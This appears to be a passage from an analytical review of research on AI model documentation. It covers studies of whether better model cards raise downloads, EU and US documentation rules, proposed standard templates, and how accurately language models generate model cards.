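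The researchers tested DocML on 16 people who had shared a model before. Eight used it and the other eight did not. Everyone received a notebook (a file of code and notes) and a poor model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, then another 20 to build a new model and update the card again.

| Result | With DocML | Without DocML |
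|---|---|---|
| People who added something about ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Planted contradictions corrected | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| People who kept the card and notebook notes consistent in the first task | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The evidence that DocML gets people to write about ethics is weak. Three of the 16 people did, all of them in the DocML group. If those three were going to write about ethics anyway, they would all end up in that group by chance one time in ten. One of them also had a technical problem and got access to DocML only near the end. Without that person, two of the remaining seven people in the DocML group wrote about ethics, and both would end up there by chance one time in five.

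DocML didn't help people find existing mistakes either. Only one person in the DocML group corrected two of the contradictions, and that person had hardly been able to use the tool. The consistency result is more convincing because the mechanism is obvious. DocML keeps the card's text inside the notebook, so authors don't have to maintain two copies.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their lab study couldn't properly test whether prompts work, because they had just told both groups about model cards. An author with a deadline and no researcher watching might ignore the panel. The researchers would have preferred to follow developers over a long period, but thought this infeasible because so few people were writing model cards.

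### Do better cards attract more users?

If better cards brought more downloads, authors would have a reason to write them that didn't depend on an employer or a hub. One respondent in Hugging Face's study believed they do, and wrote that without a card "nobody will use your model".

In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether detailed cards affect downloads. From the 5,000 most downloaded models, they chose 42 that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. For comparison, they picked 92 similar models at random and left their cards unchanged. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before the new cards appeared with those in the three weeks after.

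Downloads rise and fall for many reasons, so the researchers subtracted the change in downloads for the comparison group from the change for the models with new cards. If downloads rose by 10% with new cards and by 4% without, the estimated effect would be 6 percentage points.

| | Models given cards | Change in their downloads | 95% confidence interval | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
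| First batch, week of 7 November | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% | +2.4% |
| Second batch, week of 14 November | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% | Not significant |

The second batch suggests a large benefit from 40 minutes' work, and the first suggests none. Liang and colleagues say Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of upload for both batches, and the comparison models were tracked over the same holiday.

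Combining the batches doesn't give a clear answer, because the result depends on how they are weighted. Counting every model equally gives an average rise of about 12% for the 42 models. Giving more weight to the batch with the narrower margin of error, as statisticians often do, gives about 3%. Neither figure subtracts any change in the comparison group. A few models that happened to become popular in late November could account for much of the difference between the batches.

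Three weeks may also be too short to see a better card's effect on downloads. Many downloads come from software that fetches the same model repeatedly, and a better card can't affect those. New users who choose the model because of its card might take months to show up in the totals.

The experiment is mentioned in the preprint's abstract but not in the abstract of the version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2024 under the title *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*. The last sentence of the published abstract describes the work as an assessment of documentation practices. This suggests that the researchers came to put less emphasis on the experiment, though leaving a result out of an abstract doesn't withdraw it.

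### What do popular models have in common?

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that did not change any cards. It compared popular and unpopular models on Hugging Face using data from 28 February. The researchers started with 2.67 million repositories and kept 66,909 that were at least six months old, took up at least 300 MiB and had two or more likes. They called the top 10% popular and the bottom 80% unpopular, ranking them separately by downloads and by likes.

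Popular models had longer cards. The median card was 451 words long for the most downloaded models and 234 for the unpopular ones. When popularity was measured by likes, the medians were 483 and 240. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to GitHub and to research papers.

Card lengths in the two groups still overlap a lot. In a random pair of one popular and one unpopular model, the popular one has the longer card about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The unpopular group also leaves out the site's least-liked models, because the two-like requirement removed about 93% of the models that had passed the age and size filters. The difference might therefore be larger among all models.

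Wu and colleagues then trained a program to tell popular models from unpopular ones, using 26 features of their repositories. Given one of each, it picked out the popular one about 86% of the time when popularity was measured by downloads and 85% when it was measured by likes. Card length was the most useful feature. When the researchers shuffled the lengths among the models, the program's score fell by 3.5 percentage points for downloads and 6.7 for likes.

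Length is only a rough guide to what a card contains. The researchers read 18 of the popular cards and found that 17 included example code, while 12 discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Their program had no feature for such sections, so it couldn't distinguish a long card full of advertising from one that describes the model's failures.

### Why correlation doesn't show that cards cause popularity

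Wu and colleagues say their results don't show that longer cards make models popular. Models with longer cards could be more popular even if nobody read the cards. For example, suppose companies and hobbyists each publish 100 models. Companies write long cards for 80 of theirs, and half of all company models become popular because people know the company. Hobbyists write long cards for 20 of theirs, and a tenth of all hobbyist models become popular. If card length makes no difference within either group, 42 of the 100 models with long cards become popular, compared with 18 of the 100 with short cards.

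| | Models | Popular models |
|---|---|---|
| Company, long card | 80 | 40 |
| Hobbyist, long card | 20 | 2 |
| **All long cards** | **100** | **42** |
| Company, short card | 20 | 10 |
| Hobbyist, short card | 80 | 8 |
| **All short cards** | **100** | **18** |

Models with long cards are more than twice as likely to be popular, yet a hobbyist who wrote a longer card would gain nothing.

The real data contain signs of this. When Wu and colleagues trained their program on one kind of publisher, such as universities, and tested it on another, such as companies, its accuracy for downloads fell by about 17 percentage points on average. They also didn't fully account for publishers' reputations. Chae and colleagues found that, among the 500 most-downloaded models, the developer's identity predicted governance-related wording in the card far better than downloads did.

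A model's quality can also affect both how complete its card is and how often people download it. *Model Hubs and Beyond* by Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) found a weak tendency for models with more complete cards to perform better. A team that trains a good model may be more careful about everything, including the card, and people may download the model because it works well.

Popularity could also lead to fuller cards, because users of a popular model ask questions and its author may expand the card to answer them. Wu and colleagues recorded cards and popularity on the same day, so their data can't show which came first. Comparing old versions of the cards with later downloads would help establish the order, but it wouldn't account for reputation or quality. To account for those, researchers would need to choose at random which models get better cards, and Liang and colleagues recommend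 larger randomised studies.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. *Article 53* gives the provider, meaning whoever puts the model on the EU market, four duties:

- keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, for the EU's AI Office to request
- give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems
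- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

The second duty matters most to reusers. The information has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and *Annex XII* to the Act lists the minimum contents. They include the intended tasks, any acceptable use policy, the release date, the licence, the architecture and number of parameters, relevant software versions, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. A card with all of this would fill many of the gaps that cause problems in fine-tuning and licensing.

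The EU AI Act's disclosure duty would do less for evaluation, because Annex XII doesn't list test results, which belong in the documentation for the AI Office. Model providers also owe this information only to companies that integrate the model into an AI system, so a student who downloads a model to study it has no right to the information.

A provider can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. The code includes a Model Documentation Form, which gathers the required information in one place and marks which items are for companies that build on the model and which are for regulators. Signing the code doesn't oblige a provider to publish the form. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties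 but must show in some other way that it meets them.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office couldn't enforce the duties until 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), but not the duties for general-purpose models.

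### Which models on a hub fall outside the law?

Article 53 exempts providers of many open models from the duty that would help reusers most. They don't have to keep the technical documentation or inform other companies if they release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and share it, and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

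The exemption is based on the assumption that people can find what they need in the public files. That is reasonable for the architecture, which is in the configuration file, but people can't tell from the weights where the training data came from. The condition about usage information gives providers of large open models a legal reason to write at least part of a card, because they risk losing the exemption if they publish nothing about how to use the model.

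Charging for a model ends the exemption. According to PPC Land, the exemption also ends if the model has a dual licence that is free for some users but paid for commercial use, or if users must give personal data in exchange for access, unless the data is strictly for security.

Most models on Hugging Face are probably too small or too specialised for the exemption to matter. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A common estimate of training operations is 6 × parameters × training tokens. By that estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens took 1.2 × 10²² operations, about an eighth of the threshold, while one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10²³, well above it.

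People who adapt a model rarely become providers. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that they do so only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the limit is about 50,000 times that.

| Model on the hub | Must its provider inform companies that build on it? |
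|---|---|
| Image classifier, or language model below 10²³ operations | No |
| Ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy | No |
| Derived model that took more than a third of the original's computation | Yes, about the changes, unless the open-source exemption applies |
| Large model that meets the open-source conditions | No, but it needs a copyright policy and training summary |
| Large model with a paid commercial licence | Yes |
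| Model that the Act classes as a systemic risk, generally above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, even if it is open-source |

The law therefore covers some base models but almost none of the models people make from them. If a base model's developer documents it properly, people who build on it can copy or link to that information, but they have no duty to record their own data and settings. Authors who do have duties may not know it. In *TechOps* (2025), practitioners who gave feedback on a set of documentation templates reported that many people without legal training don't know what the Act requires them to document.

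California's law on frontier models helps even fewer people who reuse models. Chae and colleagues put its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times what the 8-billion-parameter model needed. They describe the law as requiring developers to disclose safety risks, which would not help someone looking for a learning rate or a chat format.

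## Would standard templates or machine-written cards close the gaps?

Authors with the time or a legal duty to document a model still have to decide what to write. A standard template could settle that, and a language model could do much of the writing. Both should help with information that authors have but don't publish clearly, though neither can do much about information that nobody wrote down.

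### How many questions would a standard card answer?

People who can't find information about a model often ask on its discussion board, so the boards give a rough picture of what cards leave out. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025), in *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, collected discussions from Hugging Face's model pages between May 2022 and January 2024. They removed discussions that were very short, not in English, or about models with no likes or no downloads. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to identify the discussions that contained a question, which left 11,278.

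The median response was 24 words long, which suggests that a line or two in the card would often have been enough. Of the discussions, 4,820 got a response within a day, 2,962 got one later, and 3,496 had none when the researchers collected the data.

Toma and colleagues write in their abstract that 40.1% of the questions went unanswered, but that figure is the share of discussions still marked open. Of all 11,278 discussions, 28.8% were open and unanswered. They also conclude that a question without a response in the first day is unlikely ever to get one. That is too pessimistic, because 46% of the discussions with no response after a day eventually got one.

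Toma and colleagues read a random sample of 372 discussions, which contained 419 questions, to find out how many of the questions belonged in a model card. They manually matched 178 of them (42.5%) to a part of Mitchell and colleagues' original template where the answer would go.

| What people asked about | Questions | Place in the original template? |
|---|---|---|
| Model details, such as training, licence and architecture | 88 | Yes |
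| Intended use | 38 | Yes |
| Training data | 27 | Yes |
| Tests, test data and metrics | 25 | Yes |
| How to use the model | 82 | No |
| Particular errors and bugs | 41 | No |
| Future versions | 36 | No |
| How to fine-tune it or train a similar model | 25 | No |
| Memory and hardware | 19 | No |
| Other | 38 | No |

None of the 419 questions belonged under the template's headings for factors, ethical considerations or caveats. Those sections can still be useful, since the people a model might harm rarely post on its discussion board.

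The 42.5% is much higher than the 11% of threads that Liu and colleagues labelled as about documentation or example code, but the two groups counted different things. A question about a licence, for example, is a licensing question, even though its answer belongs in the card.

### Why 42.5% is an upper limit

A template provides a heading but doesn't guarantee a useful answer. An author can write "web data" under Training Data, and a reader who wants to know whether the data included a particular test will still have to ask. Other authors don't know the answer or don't want to give it. The 42.5% is therefore the most the original template could have achieved for these questions, even if every author had used it.

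Readers also miss answers that are already there. In 22 cases, the answer was available when the person asked, although sometimes only in the model's tags or the base model's card. Toma and colleagues don't say whether these 22 questions are among the 178. If all 22 are, a complete card could have supplied a missing answer to at most 156 questions, or 37%.

The researchers recommend two new sections, one on how to use the model and one on memory and hardware. Another 101 questions would fit under these sections, bringing the total to 279, or two-thirds of the questions. Many of the 82 usage questions were about prompt formats or how to load the model, and a tested example would answer both.

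Hugging Face's own template already has headings for starter code and hardware, but people still asked about both. Some of the most common topics in the full set of discussions were also facts that authors had probably recorded. For example, 515 discussions were about the longest input a model could take, which is usually in the configuration file.

### NIST's Zero Draft

The US standards institute, NIST, is preparing templates that could become an international standard, through its Zero Drafts project, announced in March 2025. A zero draft is a preliminary text, written with comments from interested groups, that a formal standards body can develop into a voluntary standard.

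NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets*, an outline from September 2025, proposed a standard that would cover datasets and models but not whole AI systems. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, asked for clearer guidance on systems, data governance and how to put the standard into practice, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

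Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) published a fuller draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, in July 2026. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans another revision, which may be the last. It will then submit the text to a standards body (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation*, 2026). After that, NIST expects to have no more influence than an ordinary contributor, so the final standard could differ a good deal from the draft.

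### A safety card, a use policy and a licence

Chae and colleagues are mainly concerned about misuse of open-weight models, and they propose three documents that refer to one another.

The first is a safety card. It has fields for the base model and its exact version or checkpoint, which Hugging Face's metadata lacks. It also has fields for any other model that generated training data or judged the model's answers, and for the share of the data that came from it. A separate table records how the model responded to harmful requests that were made directly, rephrased, framed as role-play, or spread over several turns. An author would have to replace "may produce harmful content" with a figure like the one in the template's example, "Refuses 95% of direct requests".

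The safety card would add to an ordinary model card but couldn't replace it. It records where a model came from, but it has no fields for the chat format, learning rate or memory requirements that someone would need to fine-tune it. It also leaves out performance tests unrelated to safety.

Chae and colleagues adopt Meta's use policy for Llama 4 and make it part of a redrafted Apache 2.0 licence, just as Meta's policy is part of the Llama licence. This would prevent a conflict like the one between Qwen's licence and its usage policy, but the new licence wouldn't count as open source because it restricts use.

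The redrafted licence would also require anyone who publishes a derived model to include a card stating prominently that they changed the original, though the card would not have to say how. The EU's AI Act has no such requirement for most people who fine-tune models.

Under another clause, the developer would give no assurance about where the training data came from or whether its use was legal, and the user would have to cover the developer's legal costs in some disputes. A company that built on the model would therefore bear much of the risk created by a gap in the developer's documentation.

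| Proposal | Main additions | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Toma and colleagues | Sections on usage and hardware | 101 of 419 questions would gain a place |
| NIST | Shared templates for datasets and models | A weak link with downloads |
| Chae and colleagues | Origins, safety training, misuse tests, a use policy and a new licence | No trial |

### Do cards that match the Zero Draft get more downloads?

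The evidence on downloads comes from *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026). Bajcsy and Keyrouz downloaded 1.58 million Hugging Face cards in December 2025 and compared the words in them with those in the September 2025 templates. After filtering, the templates contain 305 different words.

The study used much smaller samples to look for a link between shared template wording and downloads. It ranked the cards in each sample by how many words they shared with the templates and again by downloads, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship.

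| Sample | Cards | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100,000th model in order of downloads | 16 | 0.31 |
| Models with more than 10 million downloads | 21 | −0.04 |
| Models from five bands between 1 and 100,000 downloads | About 92 | 0.33 |

With only 16 cards, a correlation of 0.31 could easily be due to chance. The correlation of 0.33 is less likely to be, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ranks. Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest that the most popular models show no link because all their authors have invested enough in documentation. A sample of 21 is too small to establish that, since the result is also compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction.

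Even the 0.33 may have little to do with the template. A long card will contain more words from almost any list, and Wu and colleagues found that popular models have longer cards. Bajcsy and Keyrouz would need to compare cards of similar length to separate the template's effect from that of length.

The word counts also seem faulty. The list of template words that appear in none of the 1.58 million cards includes "available", "base" and "capabilities", which is hard to believe of such common words. The program probably dropped some words when it cleaned the text, so the overlap scores may be wrong too.

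Bajcsy and Keyrouz want to use such counts to keep templates up to date, because model development changes faster than standards bodies can meet. A template from 2018, for example, has no heading for a chat format. But a standard that followed these counts would also copy the gaps in existing cards. The most frequent words in the cards include "information", "needed", "optional" and "section", presumably because so many authors never replace Hugging Face's "More Information Needed" placeholders. Bajcsy and Keyrouz accept that people must review any changes.

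### One standard, but how long?

The best argument for one standard is that readers would know where to look. Mamirov and colleagues found that authors use many different section names, so people and programs can't rely on finding information under a particular heading. A shared structure would also make it easier to compare two models, and might have helped some of the 22 people who asked for information that was already available to find it themselves.

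That argument supports common headings, but not a lot of them. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) sorted the contents of 48 unusually full model cards into a template with 32 parts. The cards came from the 1,000 top-ranked models on Hugging Face, and each had at least 1,000 words of description. Even with cards this detailed, about a third of the parts stayed empty.

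Some of the blanks were harmless. For example, 45 of the 48 cards had nothing on decision thresholds, which matter for a spam filter but not for most chatbots. Others were real gaps, such as the memory needed to load the model, which 30 cards left out. On a long form, a reader can't easily tell the two kinds apart.

A short set of headings for every model, with extra sections for particular types of model, would leave fewer irrelevant blanks. NIST's outline has a main template with extensions in its appendices. But the extensions soon make the template large. When Bajcsy and Keyrouz drew it as a tree, they couldn't fit legible labels on the version with the appendices.

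The safety card is long too, with more than 100 boxes to tick. Chae and colleagues discuss the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and crowd out more useful information. They reply that people who build on models are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. Many are, but the beginners on Hugging Face's forums also need to find the prompt format, and even experts have limited time to read.

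The safety card's tick boxes have one advantage over free text. For some items, an author can choose "Unknown" or "Not tested", so a reader can distinguish an author who didn't run a test from one who forgot to mention it. A hobbyist could complete much of the form honestly this way, but nobody has tried it to see whether hobbyists would bother.

### How does a language model write a card?

If authors won't fill in a template, a language model might do it for them, since much of the information is already available elsewhere. A paper usually describes the training data and tests, the configuration file gives the network's dimensions, and the code shows how to run the model.

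*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bread, a model that brightens dark photographs. A good card for Bread has to combine three sources. The paper describes three networks that run one after another, the code on GitHub gives the number and type of layers, and the Hugging Face page confirms that it is the same model.

Toma and colleagues built a generator called MCGenie and tested it on the same 48 models. It works in four steps:

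1. The researchers collect the files in the model's repository, leaving out the weights and the existing card.
2. They add the model's research paper, if there is one. In this test, 26 of the 48 models had a paper.
3. They shorten or remove files that are too long for the language model to read, most often the tokenizer's vocabulary.
4. They give the files and the template to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions to use nothing else, to cite a file for every statement, and to write "Insufficient information" where the files don't contain an answer.

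A generator that follows the last instruction should leave a missing licence blank, unlike the classifiers that guess it from similar models.

The researchers also tested a simpler tool, MCTidy, which is meant only to rearrange an existing card. It kept a median of 93.8% of the original information, but less than half for the worst card. The lost information included practical tips, such as adding commas to make a speech model pause. MCTidy also invented or expanded the list of intended users in 15 of the 48 cards, and in 10 it copied the template's own instructions into the ethics section.

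### How accurate were the generated cards?

Toma and colleagues used two other language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check each section that MCGenie wrote against the files it cited, and GPT-5 to settle disagreements. These checks found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). Each of the other 22 had one to three faulty sections out of 34.

The result is promising, but the check had weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own output, and the researchers didn't verify the errors the judges reported. The judges also had only the cited files, so they could check whether a statement matched its source but not whether the source was right.

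About 60% of the errors were mismatches between the card and the file it cited, typically wrong dataset sizes or training settings. These details are a small part of a card's text, but reusers copy details like these. Another 23% or so were unsupported guesses. For example, the generator inferred the language specialisation of one Korean version of Llama 2 from the model's name.

Some errors came from contradictions between sources. The generated card for Whisper large-v3, a speech recognition model, listed 80 frequency channels for the audio input and cited the paper. The configuration file sets the number at 128. The two presumably differ because the paper describes earlier versions. Someone who prepared recordings with 80 channels would have the wrong input for this model.

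BLOOM, a multilingual language model, has a vocabulary of 250,680 tokens in its paper and 250,880 in its configuration file. Both numbers may be correct, since developers often pad a vocabulary to a size that suits the hardware. The generator gave the larger number and cited both documents, but the paper didn't support it.

In cases like these, a language model could also help an author by listing every disagreement between the paper, the configuration file and the card, without having to determine which is right.

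The generated cards had about as many blanks as the human ones overall, but in different places.

| Part of the card | Blank in the 48 human-written cards | Blank in the 48 generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| How to use the model | 0 | 9 |
| Test results | 14 | 20 |
| Memory needed to load the model | 30 | 18 |
| How the developers prepared the training data | 20 | 7 |

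The test design may partly explain the missing licences, because removing the existing cards also removed their licence metadata. An author using the tool could enter the licence. The improvement in the last two rows is more interesting because it shows that a generator can find useful details that authors left out of their own cards.

The 48 models were also an easy test in one respect, because they were popular and more than half had a paper. The typical undocumented model on Hugging Face is neither popular nor described in a paper, so a generator would have much less information to use.

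### Similar text can still be false

Checking facts is slow, so researchers often measure how closely a generated card resembles a reference card instead. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Suppose the reference card contains the sentence "The licence permits commercial use", and two generators produce these versions:

| Generated sentence | Words in common, in order | ROUGE-L | True? |
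|---|---|---|---|
| "The licence forbids commercial use" | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | No |
| "Companies may sell products built on it" | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The false sentence gets a high score because only one word is wrong. The true one gets zero because it uses different words.

Toma and colleagues used a more sophisticated measure. They had a language model turn each card into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning practically identical. The generated cards scored 0.90 on average against the human-written ones, but some of the highest scores were for parts that were mostly empty in both versions.

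A generated card can score high on similarity even when it has lost nearly all its evaluation section. In another experiment, the researchers removed the papers for the 26 models that had them and generated the cards again. In 23 of the new cards, the test results and the details of the test datasets were blank. Yet the median similarity between the new cards and the first generated ones was still 0.91, about the same as between a typical generated card and a human-written one.

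Removing the configuration files had even less effect on the score, which was 0.95. Toma and colleagues conclude that these files matter little when a paper is available. But reusers would notice more missing training details, which were blank in 12 of the 46 cards written without a configuration file, compared with 2 of the original 48.

### What did MetaGAI find?

MetaGAI is a much larger test of generated documentation, with 2,541 entries for models and datasets. Each entry combines a paper, a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page. Zhang and colleagues made a reference card from all three sources, then had ten language models write cards from the paper alone and compared those cards with the reference.

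Completeness is the share of fields filled in the reference card that are also filled in the generated card. For a sample of 500 entries, three other language models rated the generated text from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness. The table shows the model card results for five of the ten generators.

| Generator | Average quality | Completeness | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.55 | 78.6% | 0.243 |
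| GPT-5-Mini | 4.28 | 21.6% | 0.207 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.00 | 18.1% | 0.246 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.94 | 73.4% | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.60 | 51.3% | 0.265 |

ROUGE-L, which measures text similarity, is not useful for judging the quality of these model cards. Its correlation with quality across the ten generators is only about −0.13, which is too weak to support Zhang and colleagues' description of text similarity as inversely related to quality. Qwen3-32B fits that description, with the highest ROUGE-L score and one of the lower quality ratings, but the overall pattern does not. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, is no more useful.

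Gemini-2.5-Flash filled fewer than one in five of the expected fields but still averaged 4.00 for quality, apparently because the judges rated only what it wrote. A card can be accurate but nearly empty, so people who reuse models need to see both the quality rating and the share of fields filled.

Zhang and colleagues also report a trade-off between faithfulness, meaning how closely the text follows its sources, and completeness. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored best on both, so the results don't show a trade-off between generators, but it still omitted about 21% of the fields.

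There are reasons to be cautious about Qwen's lead. The same Qwen model had selected the source passages for the reference cards, a smaller Qwen model had written most of the drafts that ended up in them, and a third Qwen model was one of the judges. The judges also disagreed a lot. GPT-OSS-120B's ratings correlated only weakly with Llama's (0.10) and Qwen's (0.23), and not significantly with those of one of the two human raters.

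The reference cards aren't a perfect standard either, since language models wrote them. Two doctoral students rated a sample of 100 at about 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for unedited drafts. This suggests that editing improved the cards, but some of their statements may still be wrong.

### What if nobody recorded the answer?

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B all three sources instead of only the paper, and the human ratings hardly changed. They conclude that the generator mainly struggles to find scattered details in long documents, rather than suffering from a lack of evidence. That may be right, but they reported ratings and not completeness, so the extra sources could have filled some gaps without affecting the ratings much.

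Better language models should help if the main difficulty is finding details. Toma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models will probably misread fewer numbers and handle longer files. But between 8.2% and 17.4% of the fields in the reference model cards had no answer in the paper, the GitHub repository or the Hugging Face page. The range is wide because the two language models used to edit the cards gave different results for how much was missing. The models these cards described had all three sources, which most models on Hugging Face don't have.

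Suppose an author collects 40,000 customer emails, removes the ones that mention medical problems, fine-tunes a model on the rest, and uploads only the weights, tokenizer and configuration file. The configuration file may show that the model has 32 layers and accepts 8,192 tokens, so a card generator can report both. It can't report the number of emails, why some were removed or whether the customers agreed to this use, because none of the uploaded files contain those facts. It can only leave those fields blank or make something up. A blank is better, but the reuser still doesn't have the information.

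Software could recover some missing facts by running the model, for example by measuring memory use, repeating a benchmark or trying several chat formats to see which works best. Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest giving an AI agent a card's instructions and checking whether it can install the model, run it and get the expected output. This would test a card far better than counting its words. The test would still give no information about consent or where the data came from, because those concern what people did before the model existed.

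Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check. Neither they nor Toma and colleagues measured how long checking takes or how many errors authors catch. An author who accepts a fluent draft without reading it could replace a visible gap with a mistake that is harder to notice. The blanks may be the most useful part of the draft, because they show the author what is missing while the author still remembers the answers.
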